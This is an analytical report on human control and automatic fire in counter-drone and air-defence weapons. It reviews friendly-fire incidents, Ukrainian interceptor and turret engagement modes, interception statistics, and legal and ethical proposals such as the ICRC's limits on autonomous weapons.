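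Early press reports suggested a computer fault. The defence ministry later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, and press accounts said a small pin had sheared. It remains unclear how the failure made the gun swing and fire, which mode it was in at the time, and whether software contributed. The public account does not establish that the system had identified the soldiers as targets.

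The twin 35 mm Oerlikon gun fires about 18 rounds a second. If a soldier needed two seconds to recognise the danger and reach a working stop control, the gun could already have fired more than 35 rounds, so a stop button offers little protection. Mechanical blocks that keep the barrels from turning towards friendly troops would act sooner, and they would work whether the fault lay with the software, the machinery or the operator.

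### Failure to fire at Tower 22

The attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, shows the opposite danger. Early on 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone struck the base while most of its 350 troops were asleep, killing three soldiers. The first explanation, from anonymous officials quoted in The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*, was that the defenders mistook it for a returning American drone.

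A week later, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford reported a different preliminary finding in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, which makes that explanation less certain. The drone may have flown too low for the base to detect, in which case nobody decided to let it pass. The base also had no weapon that could shoot it down.

The only counter-drone defences were electronic systems that could disable a drone or disrupt its path, according to Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*, a copy of a Washington Post article on the Army's investigation. Manual operation is an inference from the equipment and the reported confusion. The time available after detection is unknown, or zero if the drone went undetected. Automatic fire could not have helped without earlier detection, and an automatic jammer might have failed against a drone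 on a programmed route.

The Army investigation concluded that the attack was most likely preventable. The base had received an intelligence warning about 90 minutes beforehand, according to Iran Times (2025), and the investigators blamed complacency, indecision and negligence. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that four officers faced disciplinary action.

Higher command had also refused the outpost's request for an air-defence system. Responsible Statecraft says this appears to contradict the investigators' criticism that the base's leaders failed to appreciate the risk. In the 90 minutes, the leaders could have woken the troops and sent them to shelter, but they could not have obtained a new weapon.

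### Kuwait and El Paso in 2026

Investigators have not publicly settled the causes of two episodes from early 2026. On 2 March, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggests ground-based missiles.

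But unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down the F-15s (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). According to Air Data News, the reports describe a single aircraft firing three missiles. If so, a pilot probably made the decision to fire, and the incident provides no evidence about automatic fire from the ground. Central Command would not confirm the fighter's role, and it is not known what the pilot saw or for how long.

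In February, US border officers near Fort Bliss in Texas used a high-energy laser, with the Pentagon's permission, against what they believed was a Mexican cartel's drone, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration then ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, but reopened it within hours.

The object may have been a party balloon. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) cites one source who called it a balloon, and TWZ describes several reports that it was a metallic balloon. Sources disagree about whether the laser hit anything, and OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that it did not hit a target.

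On 26 February the US military shot down a US border agency's drone with a laser. This is the clearest recent case of a counter-drone weapon destroying a friendly drone, though the account comes from members of Congress and not from a published investigation. The members blamed poor coordination and criticised the government for bypassing a bill on operator training.

The public accounts of both laser shots omit the engagement mode, what the operator's display showed and how much time the operator had. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Senator Tammy Duckworth had called for an independent investigation. The military and the aviation authority were planning or conducting joint laser tests that month.

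### Causes by mode

The table groups cases by the mode in use at the time, as far as the evidence allows. "People decided" means that the sources attribute the shot to a person but don't establish whether the system had proposed it.

| Mode | Case | Time to decide | Main causes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Under 5 minutes | Wrong identification and misread altitude during a surface battle; the official review mainly blamed Iran |
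| Manual, probably | Flight 752, 2020 | Under 5 minutes | Misaligned radar, failed message, firing without approval, weak command |
| Manual, inferred | Tower 22, 2024 | Unknown after detection; warning 90 minutes before | Poor preparation; possible failure to detect or identify the drone; no suitable weapon |
| Semi-automatic, probably | Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Broad criteria, transponder fault, poor communications, training to trust the system |
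| Automatic, supervised | F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | Not published | False track, misunderstood order, engagement not aborted |
| People decided | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not published | Faulty identification equipment, poor teamwork, late order to stop |
| Unknown | Lohatla gun, 2007 | Probably seconds to stop it | Mechanical failure, with details unresolved |
| Unknown; probably a fighter pilot | F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | No public finding |
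| Unknown | Border agency drone, 2026 | Unknown | Poor coordination, according to lawmakers |

Only one of these cases clearly involved automatic engagement, but that does not show that automatic mode is safer. Crews may use it less often, or mostly in places with few friendly aircraft. Calculating an error rate for each mode requires the numbers of correct and wrongful engagements, and armed forces rarely publish either.

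American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in 2003, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 52%. A crew probably approved one of the two shots, and the system fired the other automatically, so the rate cannot be used to compare the two modes.

The result also depends on the measure used. Two aircraft lost in about 41,000 coalition sorties is roughly one per 20,000, which measures the danger to a friendly flight. The 18% is the share of Patriot engagements that were against the wrong target. Neither figure includes hostile aircraft that a crew wrongly left alone, and a force could reduce both by hardly firing at all.

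Published cases are also a selective sample. A government can't easily hide the loss of an airliner, but a unit that shoots down its own quadcopter may never report it. Investigations can be slow or incomplete. The American military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18 (Ricks, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004), and the Navy withheld many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. Canadian ministers complained that Iran's final report on flight 752 contained "no hard facts or evidence" (Government of Canada, *Canada confirms receipt of Iran's Accident Investigation Final Report*, 2021).

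Near misses are even harder to count than accidents. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of several near misses involving Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, so accident records alone would show no problem with automatic mode.

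## Combat use and field trials

Ukraine probably shoots down more drones than any other country, and by most public accounts its crews work in manual or semi-automatic mode. Russia launched nearly 7,500 long-range drones at Ukraine in May 2026, according to a researcher quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Armed forces seldom disclose which mode a crew used, and manufacturers describe what a weapon can do rather than what commanders allow. The best evidence therefore comes from officials, serving officers and reporters who have watched the equipment work.

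### How Ukrainian crews work

In April 2026, Senior Lieutenant Oleksandr Vorobiov, deputy chief of air defence in Ukraine's Third Army Corps, told an audience in Washington that people still make the decisions and should always have the last word. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), his corps had destroyed up to 9,000 drones in seven months along about 100 miles of front. About 700 of these were Shaheds and similar long-range types, and most of the rest were attacking or watching troops.

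Infantry have no sensors that can detect the smallest drones, so they have to spot them by eye and shoot. This limits them to manual mode, since software can't propose a target that no sensor has found. Farther from the front, interceptor crews have two to four people, who may include a pilot, an observer, a radar operator and someone to handle the explosives.

Vorobiov also gave a practical reason for keeping people involved. His unit's software easily recognises a Shahed against the sky. But when the Shahed drops to about 50 metres, the interceptor is above it and the background is forest, so the software loses the Shahed, though a person can still make it out.

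### Gun turrets

On 9 May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that troops were using a new turret against small attack drones. It can hit drones steered through fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't stop. The turret detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its path, and the operator confirms the shot with one button, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* (2026). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026), citing the Defence Ministry, reports that the turret aims itself before the operator confirms the shot and that more than ten units have the weapon.

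This is semi-automatic mode, although Euromaidan Press also calls such turrets "autonomous". Its article doesn't say how often operators reject a shot, a figure that would help show whether they check the target or simply press the button.

Sky Sentinel, a turret with a heavy machine gun, may be able to fire without an operator pressing a button. The Kyiv Post quoted its developers as saying that once it has radar data it "detects, tracks, calculates the trajectory, and fires. All autonomously", which describes fully automatic mode. But UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian outlet that interviewed them, explains the claim by saying that no soldier has to aim the turret by hand. A turret that aims itself can still require an operator's permission to fire, so the developers' claim does not establish which mode crews use in combat.

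The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) puts the price at $150,000 and lists short range and bad weather among the weapon's limitations. Range affects whether there is enough time for approval to be practical. If the gun opened fire at one kilometre, a Shahed flying at 185 km/h would take about 19 seconds to reach the gun. A missile at 800 km/h, the highest speed the developers mention, would take less than five seconds.

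### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone chases an attacking drone and rams it or explodes beside it. Pilots fly the Sting, an early and widely used model, in manual mode. They wear video goggles, steer the drone into the Shahed and set off the charge by hand, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication.

Newer models take over part of the flying. Maria Varenikova of The New York Times watched the manufacturer SkyFall demonstrate its P1-SUN against a replica Shahed. Her report, reposted by JL (2026), in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, describes these steps:

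1. The pilot launched the interceptor and guided it into the sky.
2. The software found the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the screen.
3. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, ordered the interceptor to follow it and let go of the controls.
4. When the interceptor was close enough to hit, the pilot pressed a button to attack.

The software proposed the target, and the pilot looked at it before approving the attack. The long-range version can detect a target up to 800 metres away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). The pilot's time to decide depends on the direction of approach. The 80 m/s interceptor in the earlier example would need about 28 seconds to catch a Shahed from behind but only six to meet it head-on. It could not catch a jet-powered drone from behind.

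The operator of an interceptor from the start-up MaXon follows targets on a display, selects one and gives the order to engage. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it and attacks without further help, according to *Next-generation interceptors*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry says this automates 95% of the interception cycle, from launch to destruction.

The 95% figure describes execution and gives little indication of who decides. Because a person selects the target and orders the attack, the MaXon system is closer to manual mode than the P1-SUN, even though its operator does less. But the MaXon operator commits to the attack before the interceptor has a close view of the target. If the interceptor breaks off when it can't recognise a Shahed, its own identification adds a safeguard. If it instead seeks the nearest object that resembles one, it could attack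 an aircraft the operator never chose, much as the Patriot missile did over Iraq in 2003.

DroneXL reports that the operator presses two buttons, and it describes a "final strike order". The ministry mentions only the order to engage, so it is unclear whether the operator gets a second chance to refuse.

A third design, ZIRKA, finds and follows a target by itself, but the operator decides whether to lock on, according to Channel 24's *Український дрон навчили самостійно переслідувати реактивні "Шахеди"* (2026). The developers plan to add automatic flight to the target and automatic detonation.

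| Weapon | Who selects the target | Who approves the attack | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | Pilot | Pilot | Manual |
| P1-SUN with AI | Software proposes, pilot accepts | Pilot, just before the attack | Semi-automatic |
| MaXon interceptor | Operator | Operator, before the close approach | Manual, with automated execution |
| ZIRKA | Software proposes, operator accepts | Operator, at the latest when locking on | Semi-automatic |
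| Turret announced in May 2026 | Software | Operator, after automatic aiming | Semi-automatic |
| Sky Sentinel | Software, according to its developers | Not published | Unknown in combat |

In a study for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, Terzi and Khomovska also found that interceptors close on their targets "in manual or semi-automatic mode". They may be describing how the drone steers, not who approves the attack. They drew on official data and interviews with serving air-defence personnel, and acknowledge that much of the relevant information is classified.

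Interceptors that use AI were still a small part of the defence in mid-2026. SkyFall told Varenikova that its drones had made thousands of interceptions, but that AI had helped with only dozens of the hits on Shahed types since November. Each pilot handled one mission at a time. Vorobiov said that Shaheds used to fly in a line, so a team could destroy them one by one, but that tens now arrive at once.

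SkyFall is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. This would save time and still leave the decision to a human, provided a pilot had to approve the strike. Company officials and military commanders insist on that approval. Varenikova describes it as an ethical limit and no longer a technical one, although telling friendly forces from enemy ones remains difficult. DroneXL points out that nobody has publicly explained what would happen to the approval step if hundreds of Shaheds arrived faster than operators could approve strikes on them.

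### What the interception figures measure

Ukraine publishes many interception figures, but they don't separate manual engagements from semi-automatic or automatic ones. They also count different things.

Two outside organisations give broadly consistent results for late 2025. Kyiv Dialogue put the interception rate for drones at 80% in October, down from 87% in September. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that 886 of the 5,131 drones launched in December (17%) had struck something. Both probably depend on Ukrainian Air Force reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

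Interception rates peaked at around 95% in the spring of 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent, when most of the attackers had propellers. Russia then switched to jet-powered drones that can reach 500 or 600 km/h:

- On 30 September the Air Force reported a record 84% of jet drones "shot down or jammed", according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).
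- In October as a whole, about a third got through, as Katola (2026) reported in *From laser to F-16 cannon*.
- In a week of late November, the General Staff claimed 77% of jet drones shot down and 91% of other drones "neutralised", a broader term. The figures are in Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.
- On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, gave 80% for jet drones and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation", according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

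Vivdych also reports that the defence failed to stop 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others in the November week. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that about 1,100 jet drones and 780 others attacked. Jet drones therefore made up nearly 60% of the attackers but almost 80% of those the defence failed to stop.

The drop in interception rates after the spring is therefore better evidence of how drone speed affects a defence than of how well any mode works. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Speed alone would reduce a minute to about 20 seconds, so the six-second figure presumably also reflects late detection. The earlier example allowed ten seconds for a single approval, so a crew with only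 six needs earlier warning, a quicker way to approve or permission to fire automatically.

In February 2026, Ukraine's Air Force said that interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the drones the country destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). The Insider later put their share of targets as high as 45%. President Zelensky's figure of 68%, reported by UNITED24 Media, is their average success rate rather than their share of the drones destroyed. Interceptors could succeed on most of their flights and still account for a minority of the drones brought down, because guns, missiles and jammers deal with the others.

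Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* quotes Fedorov as saying that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled. The headline wrongly presents this as a doubling of the overall interception rate, which would be impossible if that rate was already above 50%.

Published video is less reliable still, since units have little reason to release footage of a miss. Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones* describes a count of 22,054 interceptions in open sources, including 1,257 of long-range Shahed types. Only ten involved jet drones, and the article concludes that jets were a tiny part of the threat. But such a count leaves out drones that escape, so it would underrepresent any type that is hard to hit. It would also miss most attacks on friendly drones.

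### Israel, the Red Sea and the war with Iran

There is much less public evidence about engagement modes outside Ukraine. Israel's broad position on human judgement at the UN talks does not show how crews use its rocket and drone defences.

The clearest account of who decided to fire in the Red Sea concerns USS Gettysburg's mistaken attack on American jets in 2024, but it leaves unclear which mode Aegis was in. There has been no comparable public investigation of successful shots at Houthi drones.

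American forces in Iraq and Syria have relied on Coyote interceptors and, as a last defence, on rapid-fire guns built to stop rockets and mortar rounds, according to RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*. In one attack in Syria, Coyotes brought down several drones, but another got through and injured allied Kurdish fighters. The guns can fire automatically, but crews may not have used them in that mode.

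During the 2026 war with Iran, the United States, Israel and the Gulf states fired hundreds of expensive missiles at cheap Iranian drones. According to Varenikova, Ukraine offered its interceptor drones as an alternative, but without AI systems, so pilots presumably had to fly them all the way to the target. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian interceptors and specialists later helped defend American bases in the region, which suggests that trained crews were as much in demand as the aircraft.

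### American trials and purchases

In September 2024 the Pentagon chose defence against small drones as the focus of Replicator 2, the second round of a programme for fielding equipment quickly. It aimed to provide "meaningfully improved" protection for important bases within two years. Albon (2024) reported in *For Replicator 2, Army wants AI-enabled counter-drone tech* that the Army was especially interested in software that could help decide how to engage a drone. Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, said the step most in need of improvement was working out what to do after detection. Such software supports manual or semi-automatic engagement and does not require automatic fire.

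Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon set up in August 2025, has since run large equipment tests, worked on common safety standards and bought more weapons. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said at a meeting a year later that there was still "a ton of work to do" (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*). Some of the equipment in use is manual. In May 2026, for example, airmen in Wyoming took a firing qualification with a Smart Shooter sight, shooting at balloons carried by a drone.

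The Pentagon has published little data from its trials on reaction times, wrongful engagements or the number of operators each system needs. Public reports more often give the number of drones brought down, such as the ten or more that Coyote disabled in Army trials. A buyer can't tell from that number how many people the defence needed or whether it would have spared a friendly aircraft.

The most detailed American evidence on staffing is *Interceptor Training and Employment* (2026) by Bower and Martire, two soldiers who took a P1-SUN course in Ukraine. They describe a two-person crew for each interceptor. The pilot flies, while the navigator manages the route, talks the pilot onto the target and keeps the antenna pointed at the drone. Nearly half of a class of 30 to 40 failed the initial flying test, although most had just completed a three-week preparatory course.

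Adding crews helps only up to a point. Bower and Martire report that six to eight aircraft can operate in one area before they crowd the radio frequencies that carry their video. With two people per aircraft, six to eight interceptors require 12 to 16 people. They also found it difficult to identify friendly forces, especially where the areas that different teams defend overlap.

Bower and Martire considered push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needs excellent radar and costly cameras and relies on AI that often fails. Two months later, a Ukrainian unit made its first confirmed combat interceptions with the MaXon system, whose interceptors cost about $3,500 each, according to DroneXL. This weakens the cost objection, although the price may not include the radar. A few successful interceptions do not show how the system performs in bad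 weather, against decoys or among friendly drones.

The U.S. Army paper on Sky Sentinel recommends that the Army adopt similar low-cost automated defences. But Ukraine's results may not apply to a base in the United States. Ukraine's airspace has been closed to civil flights since 2022, and a crew there can often assume that a fast drone on a familiar attack route is hostile. If the crew holds fire, the drone may destroy a power station or an apartment block, so the risk from stray bullets and wreckage can be justified.

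American bases together report one or two drone incursions a day, according to a software company's founder quoted in Vincent (2026), *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*. She said the Air Force command that runs transport flights wants software of the kind her company is developing, to help sort the drones' operators into "careless, clueless, or criminal". She also said that officers on recent deployments had recorded sightings in spreadsheets and rebuilt them as slides for their commanders each day. She has a product to sell, but if she is right, some units still lack a reliable record of what normally flies near them, so they can't estimate how often an automatic gun would aim at something harmless.

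## Arguments over letting a machine decide to fire

The case for letting a machine open fire is stronger for counter-drone systems than for most other weapons. The target has nobody on board and is often on its way to attack something. If the defence reacts too slowly, people on the ground may die. Human crews also make mistakes, and some have shot down airliners and friendly jets.

In *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, Davidovic (2022) argues that a person should confirm each target if that makes the system safer. She doubts that there is a moral reason to add a person if the system works as well or better alone. Her examples include ship defences that have to react faster than people can.

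This test compares the machine with real crews. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) defends that comparison and answers two critics, Schwarz and Renic, who want any comparison to use autonomous weapons as they really behave, not an imagined, perfectly rational machine. Their demand is reasonable, but nobody can yet meet it for counter-drone systems because armed forces don't publish error rates for each mode. The case for delegation therefore rests mainly on the shortage of time, which anyone can calculate, and much less on evidence that the machine makes fewer mistakes.

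### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes banning weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

The reasoning is that a commander who switches on an automatic gun can't tell which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where, and so must judge in advance whether every shot it might fire, across the whole area and period, would be lawful. The commander can do this only if the limits are tight. The table applies the proposed restrictions to an automatic gun at the fuel depot.

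| ICRC restriction | Effect on the gun |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | It may fire at one-way attack drones, but not at commercial quadcopters that soldiers use for scouting |
| Limited duration and area | The commander sets an end time and a zone, such as one hour and 3 km |
| Limited number of engagements | It stops after, say, 20 targets until a person renews the permission |
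| No civilians or civilian objects present | It may operate in a closed military area, but not beside a town |
| Supervision and timely intervention, as far as feasible | A person watches it and can switch it off |
| Self-neutralisation where supervision is not feasible | It disables itself |

The restriction on targets would have the largest effect. Troops near the front face far more small drones than Shaheds, and many of the small ones are commercial models. A crew would have to approve each shot at those, even in airspace with no civilian aircraft.

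The proposal does not cover semi-automatic weapons or decision-support software. A crew that approves everything the software suggests would therefore be exempt from the new restrictions but still bound by existing law.

### Eight conditions for automatic fire

Supporters and critics of delegation propose overlapping conditions. Some are easy to check with a map or a stopwatch, while others require long trials.

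Restricting automatic fire to uncrewed targets is meant to prevent the worst mistake, shooting down an aircraft with people in it. The restriction is stricter than the ICRC proposal, whose examples of objects that are military by nature include fighter jets and warships, and the American exemption for local defence, which covers any materiel. A reviewer can easily check which types of target the software may attack, but needs test flights to find out whether it recognises a light aircraft with its transponder off.

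The ICRC and the Pentagon both want limits on where and when a machine may fire, because the situation may change after the commander has assessed it. Anyone can check a timer and the boundaries on a map, but the reviewer also has to check where rounds, wreckage and radio signals go, since a drone hit inside the zone can fall outside it.

Testing software where it will be used guards against a classifier that performs well on a desert range and then mistakes the local traffic for drones. The American directive requires realistic tests, and the ICRC would ban weapons too unpredictable for testing to help, probably including those that keep learning after activation. If the software wrongly fires on a proportion p of harmless tracks, the chance that it handles n of them without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 harmless tracks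 in a row without an error. A base could collect them by running the software for several weeks with no weapon connected and recording what it would have fired at. The count should start again after any change to the classifier.

In *Disciplined Autonomy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Bill Edwards proposes a similar progression, in which software would at first only observe, then advise, and later act within tight limits. Edwards directs counter-drone operations and training at the company ENSCO, so he has a commercial interest in the field, but following his advice would slow sales of automatic weapons.

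Edwards also insists that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, which is the reason for having a named commander turn the mode on. This should prevent a system from running automatically because the previous shift left it that way, or because an officer misunderstood the setting, as happened before the F/A-18 loss in 2003. A log can record who activated the mode but not whether that person understood it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe briefings in which subordinates repeat the mission and the commander's intent back to the commander. An operator could likewise repeat back the zone, the permitted targets and the end time.

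A working veto lets a person stop a mistake that the software can't detect. The ICRC and several campaign groups want people to be able to intervene. Trainers can test whether the veto works by adding simulated friendly aircraft to an exercise and counting how many the supervisor saves.

The same groups want an emergency stop that deactivates the whole weapon, in case a gun fires out of control or a friendly aircraft arrives during an attack. This may be the easiest of the eight conditions to check. The crew can press the button and measure how long the weapon takes to stop, then repeat the test with the main software shut down.

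A safe response to lost contact prevents a weapon from continuing to operate when nobody can stop it. The ICRC wants weapons that people can't supervise to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that deactivates them. It cites a 1907 convention that required naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. Testers can check the response by cutting the link. Choosing the response is harder, because if a gun always stops firing when it loses contact, an enemy has a reason to jam the link.

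A system's records help investigators assign responsibility and engineers fix faults. Edwards, in Small Wars Journal, wants software decisions to be auditable. An inspector can test the records by trying to reconstruct an old engagement from them. The records need to include vetoes, near misses and harmless tracks as well as shots, because investigators can't tell from a log of shots alone how often the system nearly fired at the wrong thing.

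### Whether human control has already become nominal

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that some human vetoes in air defence already exist on paper but are useless in practice. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and studied four kinds of system involved in shooting down the wrong aircraft. Their cases include Iran Air flight 655, Malaysia Airlines flight 17, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and the Patriot losses of 2003.

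According to Bode and Watts, engineers and armed forces handed tasks to the machine in small steps over several decades, and operators changed from controllers into monitors. The operator's role became both minimal and "impossibly complex", because operators have little to do while the system works but must understand it well enough to overrule it within seconds when it fails. By continuing to use such systems, armed forces came to accept this reduced role without openly deciding to. Bode and Watts fear that this unspoken standard will undermine attempts to write a stricter one into a treaty.

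A 1987 American law allows missile defences to use lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined that phrase. Hawley, the Army psychologist, wrote that "a warm body" at the control station was enough to satisfy the requirement.

The study is good evidence that human control can fail in this way, but weaker evidence that it has declined everywhere. Its catalogue records what systems can do, including how fast they react and how many targets they can handle. Bode and Watts acknowledge that crews may not use the automatic functions and that the rules of engagement are often secret. Because they chose cases that ended in disaster, their study can't show how often operators stopped a mistake. People also seem to have chosen flights 655 and 752 as targets with little help from automation. The Patriot losses support the argument best. To show a decline, the study would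 also need a measure of how well crews controlled older weapons.

Orders and training became stricter after the Patriot losses, which suggests that standards can also rise. Bode and Watts acknowledge that armed forces made some tactical changes, but object that those forces never reconsidered whether to keep automating.

Other writers have answered this kind of criticism without addressing the study. Wood (2025) urges critics of autonomous weapons to identify actual problems and stop "chasing phantom concerns" based on misunderstandings of technology and military operations. This reply is weak here because the Patriot shootings were real.

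Davidovic accepts that an operator's control can be an illusion, and adds a reason that applies even when the operator has plenty of time. Suppose testers keep rejecting a correct identification because the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers may remove that detail from the display, and the testers will agree with the machine more often. The system becomes more accurate, partly because its designers have made it easier for the operator to agree.

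Davidovic concludes that other safeguards may work better than a person's approval, and that some uses of AI may have to stop. Bode and Watts would instead require by law that the operator understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question its choices, for instance by consulting another source. Both views imply that a veto that exists only in name should not count as a safeguard. If a supervisor can check only one shot in five, the commander should treat the other four as unsupervised and set the limits accordingly.

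### Who answers for a mistake

Another objection is that responsibility for a mistake may be spread so thinly that nobody bears enough of it. Wood (2024) replies that in almost all cases some person or group is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows.

This identifies someone to question, but that person may not be the one most at fault. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of the American destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew and charged the captain and a chief petty officer. Safety investigators then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody responsible for the technology is known to have faced consequences. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame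 for a badly designed system.

A commander who turns on automatic fire could end up in the same position. A fair inquiry would need the test reports and the names of the people who approved the software, as well as the name of the officer on duty.

### People as targets and fire near borders

An interceptor drone that follows a shape on camera might need little more than new software to follow a person. The ICRC wants to prevent this by banning autonomous weapons that target people. It cites as a precedent the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. It also argues that such bans have not stopped armies from developing similar weapons for use against objects. The comparison with mines is imperfect because an inspector can examine a mine's fuse, while two interceptors programmed for different targets may look identical.

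Supporters of delegation disagree on this point. Those whose argument rests on drones having nobody on board can accept the ban without giving anything up. Davidovic would find that harder. She considers a base-defence system that targets anyone in enemy uniform who approaches with a rocket launcher, and is not persuaded that this differs morally from an operator selecting one such person on equally good information.

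Automatic fire near a border also risks escalation. If a neighbouring state's drone strayed across, the gun would shoot it down before an officer could decide to let it go. The ICRC lists escalation among the risks of autonomous weapons, and Edwards warns in Small Wars Journal that delegating decisions too early can cause it.

A reasonable reply is that losing a drone gives a government less cause for retaliation than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The episode supports the reply, but it also shows that the loss of a drone can bring two countries close to open conflict. A commander can reduce the risk by barring automatic fire in a strip along the border and against drones that only watch.

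### Alternatives to the "loop" test

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a person is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The test also leaves out the quality of the person's involvement. DiNapoli cites a former operator of the land version of Phalanx, who said the operator "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon to track and destroy a projectile.

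DiNapoli would ask how far people control the whole process, including design and testing. In this view, control is generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. A commander who has read the test results, drawn the zone and chosen the permitted targets might meet that standard without being able to veto a shot, but one who takes over unfamiliar settings from the previous shift would not.

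This improves on the loop test because it covers mistakes made long before the engagement, but it does not specify how much understanding is enough. It also drops the requirement that a human be able to intervene, which is in three of the four earlier definitions DiNapoli compares. DiNapoli considers that requirement out of line with what states do. But according to the ICRC, operators who can intervene supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, with mines as an important exception. Current practice therefore seems to be a reason to keep the requirement for air defence.

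The strictest position is that a person must approve every shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the campaign group Article 36 with making human control over individual attacks central to the debate. According to DiNapoli, Peter Asaro, a founder of another campaign group, argues that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and informed person has enough time to deliberate.

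Asaro is concerned with killing people, so his argument applies less directly to shooting down a drone. But the crew can't be certain that the target is a drone until someone has checked, and individual approval provides that check. It is also less limiting than its opponents sometimes suggest. In the earlier example of drones detected at 5 km, eight well-coordinated operators could handle 40 at once.

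Extra operators don't solve the problem of speed. A jet-powered drone flying at 150 m/s covers the same 4 km in about 27 seconds. Classification and the interceptor's flight take 27.5 seconds, which leaves no time for even one approval. If sensors detected the drone at 10 km, each operator would have about 32 seconds, enough for three approvals. An army that insists on individual approval needs longer-range sensors and faster interceptors as well as more operators.

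Amoroso and Tamburrini do not want one rule for every weapon. In an earlier paper (2019), they suggest that milder forms of control may be enough for certain defensive systems, and for other weapons in very limited environments. Wood goes further, arguing that armed forces may permissibly use some weapons that nobody supervises at the moment of firing.

### A night attack near a civil air route

Suppose that at night, 40 one-way attack drones approach a base together from the east at 50 m/s. Sensors detect them 5 km away. The base has guns, interceptor drones, long-range missiles and a jammer that blocks satellite navigation. The authorities have closed the airspace within 5 km of the base, but a civil air route passes 20 km to the west. One trained operator is on duty, connected to the weapons by cable.

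If the operator approves each engagement, the defence stops five drones at the planned distance and three more closer in. The other 32 reach the base. The commander is therefore considering automatic fire.

| Condition | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only uncrewed targets | Uncertain | A light aircraft without a transponder can look like a large drone on radar |
| Bounded place and period | For guns and interceptors only | The missiles and the jamming can reach the air route |
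| Tested reliability | In part | The base has tested with birds and friendly drones, but not with stray light aircraft |
| Named commander | Yes | The base commander activates the mode for 30 minutes |
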